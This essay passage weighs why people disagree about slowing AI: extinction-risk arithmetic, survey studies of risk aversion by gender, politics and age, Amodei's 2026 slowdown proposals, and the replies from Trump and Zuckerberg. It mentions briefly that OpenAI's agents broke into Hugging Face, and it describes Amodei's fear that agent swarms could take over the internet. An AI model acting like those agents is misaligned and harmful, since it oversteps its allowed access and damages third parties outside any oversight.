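Amodei also disagrees with them about facts. He thinks careful training, testing and inspection can make the danger very small, while they think nothing like today's methods can. In the online discussion *On The Adolescence of Technology*, one reader complains that Amodei dismisses as a "hidden assumption" the claim that a powerful AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly, though the pessimists argue for it at length. Two people with exactly the same attitude to risk could disagree about that claim.

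Two people who expect enormous benefits from AI, as Andreessen and Amodei both do, could share every value and still want opposite policies if they disagreed about the risk of extinction. Suppose that curing most major diseases would prevent half of all deaths, or about 31 million a year. If slowing AI down postponed the cures by two years, 62 million people would die who might have lived, about 0.76% of everyone alive. Someone who counted only living people should accept the delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk. But someone who thought the whole risk was half a percent would have to reject the delay, because even removing all of that risk would save fewer lives than having the cures two years earlier.

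Buterin and Andreessen disagree about whether profit-seeking companies will produce enough protection without being pushed to. This is again mainly a disagreement about facts, though it also reflects one of Buterin's values, his dislike of concentrated power.

The clearest disagreement about values is between two of Bostrom's papers, which recommend very different delays because "Astronomical Waste" counts future people and the 2026 paper doesn't. As far as their published work shows, no pair in the table disagrees only about risk.

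### Are cautious people warier of AI?

Researchers can measure the public's attitudes to risk more directly. The best evidence comes from *Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence*, a paper in *PNAS Nexus* by Beatrice Magistro of Northeastern University and her colleagues. According to The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, they surveyed 3,049 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023. They asked how far people agreed, from 0 to 10, that the risks of generative AI (the kind that produces text and pictures) outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. The gap is real but modest, and both averages are below the midpoint of 5, on the optimistic side.

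Magistro and colleagues measured attitudes to risk by offering people an imaginary choice between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. More women than men took the certain $1,000. Men and women who chose the gamble had similar views of AI, and a clear gap appeared only among those who chose the certain $1,000. This is consistent with the idea that general caution about risk makes women warier of AI.

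But the measure is crude. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so anybody who is even slightly cautious should take the certain money. For someone with $40,000 a year to spend, the gamble is worth about $988 if γ is 1 and about $976 if γ is 2, so she takes the $1,000 either way. Yet Jones's cut-off for infinite wealth is 93% when γ is just above 1 and only 7% when it is 2, so the question groups together people who ought to have very different views on superintelligence.

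Magistro and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people read about an employer that was thinking of adopting generative AI. Some read that the plan was certain to create more jobs than it destroyed, and others read that the chance was lower, down to 30%. When job gains were certain, men and women supported the plan about equally. Women's support fell more sharply than men's as the chance dropped, and at 30% it averaged 2.63 out of 5, compared with 2.98 for men.

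Because the researchers chose which odds each person saw, the experiment shows that the odds changed people's support, but not that caution was the reason. Cutting the chance of job gains from 100% to 30% makes the plan more uncertain, but it also makes it worse on average, so even someone with no dislike of risk should support it less. Women may also have reacted more strongly because they have more to lose. Many work in clerical jobs that AI could take over, and women without a university degree were more exposed to this than men without one. To isolate caution, an experiment would have to compare a safe plan with a risky plan that was equally good on average.

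Men and women in the survey also expected different things from AI. When answering in their own words, more men mentioned efficiency and advances in medicine and science, while more women distrusted the promised benefits or doubted there would be any. Someone who expects few benefits from AI can reasonably oppose gambling on it without being cautious. The Persistent's *Why Women Don't Trust AI* reports that Oxford-led researchers, using a survey of around 8,000 people in Britain, also found that greater risk aversion was too simple an explanation for women's lower use of AI.

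Other surveys find small and sometimes contradictory differences between men and women. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a study of 1,151 people, women were more afraid that machines would revolt, with an average score of 3.10 against 2.95 for men. With a gap that small, a randomly chosen woman would be more fearful than a randomly chosen man about 53% of the time. Men were slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to AI, which suggests that women are not warier in every respect.

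Politics may matter as much as temperament. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that conservatives saw more risk in using AI for medical diagnosis and driverless cars. For each standard deviation increase in conservatism, perceived risk was 0.14 standard deviations higher for diagnosis and 0.22 higher for cars. The effect for AI in general was smaller and could have been due to chance. Five years later, a Republican president is the most prominent opponent of slowing AI down, so the pattern may not last.

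Even a strong correlation wouldn't show what causes what. *From Locus of Control to Fear* links fear of AI among young Arab adults to a dislike of uncertainty, but its researchers warn that a survey taken at one moment can't show which leads to the other. Disliking uncertainty may lead people to fear AI, worrying about AI may make the future feel more uncertain, or an insecure job may cause both. Nearly three quarters of the participants were women, and all were young, so the study is also a poor guide to other groups.

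### The old and the poor

The models of Bostrom and Jones predict that the old, the sick and the poor should be keenest on faster AI, because they have the least to lose and the most to gain. The limited evidence points the other way. *Attitudes towards AI*, a study of AI and personality, notes that earlier work had hinted that the elderly are more apprehensive about AI. In Magistro's survey, people with less education, who tend to earn less, were more convinced that AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

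This doesn't refute the models, which describe what people should want if superintelligence would cure ageing and make everyone rich. A 75-year-old who thinks of AI as the thing that replaced the cashier at her bank doesn't expect that. A cleaner may suspect that the gains will go to other people, and if so, Bostrom's case for speed doesn't apply to him. The questions were also about workplaces and present-day products. A fair test would be to tell people of different ages and incomes that AI could give them decades more of healthy life, and ask what chance of human extinction they would accept in return.

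Even then, old people might refuse, because many of them care more about their grandchildren than about living another century. A model that counts only a person's own years can't account for this.

### How Amodei came to want a slowdown

Amodei's views are easier to follow than most people's because he has published them in long essays. "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) describes what powerful AI could do for biology, neuroscience, poor countries, peace and people's working lives. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), he explained that he had wanted the earlier essay to give people something inspiring to fight for, which he thought both accelerationists and safety advocates had failed to do.

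The January essay turned to the dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought its remedies were more worth reading than its warnings. Amodei still had little patience with "doomerism", which he said had often sounded like religion or science fiction. But SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest.

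By September he wanted companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that:

- every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did
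- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei didn't propose a halt. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He says current models are a "gold mine" of insight, so extra time is now worth having. This is close to Bostrom's argument for developing AI quickly and pausing late, though Amodei wants the extra time before models reach "critical levels of capability".

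His account of his values has hardly changed. The September essay begins with the diseases AI could cure, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He survived an early cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago, so he has as much reason as anyone to resent delay. His position therefore seems to have changed in response to new evidence.

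Critics who want a longer delay also disagree with him about facts. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the two countries negotiate. Different assumptions about how quickly research reduces the risk can lead to very different delays. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If research halves it every year, it falls to 5% after two years and 1% after a little over four. If research cuts it by only a tenth each year, it is still about 16% after two years and takes about 28 years to reach 1%.

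### The employees and the prisoner's dilemma

Amodei borrowed his slogan from "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It asks the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed. A few days later Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter is cautious enough that people who disagree about whether to slow down now could all sign it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI itself said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

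The letter asks for government help because AI companies face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. If five companies contribute equally to the danger, one that slows down alone loses customers to the other four and removes at most a fifth of the risk. A director who is terrified of AI may therefore keep building it, so her company's speed reveals little about her attitude to risk.

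Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, may be the best example of someone whose attitude to risk changed. He had been a leading accelerationist, but Axios reports that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He then said that the industry might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. The attack was new evidence, but he already knew that AI agents could misbehave. People can give more weight to a danger they have lived through than to one they have read about, even if they think it no more likely than before.

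### Trump and Zuckerberg object

President Trump rejected Amodei's call at once. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counts three rejections in three days. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the fears "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world. His main argument was about China: "Whoever wins AI, wins." According to Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*, he also said that the government already has great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

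The argument about China is serious, and Amodei accepts part of it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that it can't use a slowdown to overtake America. But Trump's slogan assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI can control it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody wins the race. Trump denies that this large risk exists, so he isn't accepting it for the sake of victory, and we can infer little from his position about how bold he is. He also didn't reject every precaution. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and said the White House's accord with AI companies had backed steps similar to his own first one.

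Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, doesn't deny the danger but thinks each company can deal with it on its own. In Mathur (2026), *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, he points out that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety, without asking its rivals to do the same. He argues that customers won't want AI agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable for the harm they do. According to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, he expects any company that neglects safety work to fall behind.

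That is a good argument about products that annoy their users. It is much weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the user, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Making companies liable for such harm helps, but only up to what they are worth. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, and its maker is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. Liability doesn't deter companies from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

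Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree less in practice than the headlines suggest. Both want independent evaluators. Zuckerberg says Meta will devote most of its computing power to products rather than to "racing towards recursive self-improvement". Amodei's November proposals include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. They disagree mainly about whether companies will keep such promises without an agreement or a law.

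### Who stands to gain?

Each camp has accused the other of wanting money. David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said Amodei's plan looked like "regulatory capture", in which established companies get rules that keep newcomers out. He also thought fear of lawsuits, rather than altruism, motivated it. Quartz had already described the January essay as partly a "positioning statement". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read the September essay as "a marketing ploy" ahead of that sale. He also reports that China's *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

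The same suspicion applies to people who want speed. Jensen Huang, who calls the dangers overblown, runs the company that sells most AI chips. Venture capitalists such as Andreessen profit when young technology companies grow. Zuckerberg's company is trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a limit on everyone's progress might leave it permanently behind. Yudkowsky and Soares have less money at stake, but they have a book to sell and work for an institute that depends on donations from people who share their fears.

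Self-interest explains these positions a little too easily. If Zuckerberg had supported a slowdown, critics could have said he wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them, whereas Sacks thinks the rules would protect them. Amodei's request is evidence that he is sincere if Trump is right about the cost, but very weak evidence if Sacks is right.

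The sacrifices AI companies make are better evidence of their leaders' motives than critics' guesses are. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, and Altman said the company would wait until the following year to sell shares so it could concentrate on safety. Meta gave up several months of sales from Muse. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. These examples aren't conclusive, since avoiding a disaster is also good business, but they do count against the idea that company leaders talk about danger only to sell their products.

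Self-interest can also shape what people believe without anyone lying. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Amodei *has* to believe careful work can make AI safe enough, because nothing else would justify building it. The same pressure affects anyone whose career depends on a belief, including investors who need the risks to be small and campaigners who need them to be large. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees would make that promise more credible, since they would have less reason than Anthropic's shareholders to keep finding the risks acceptable.
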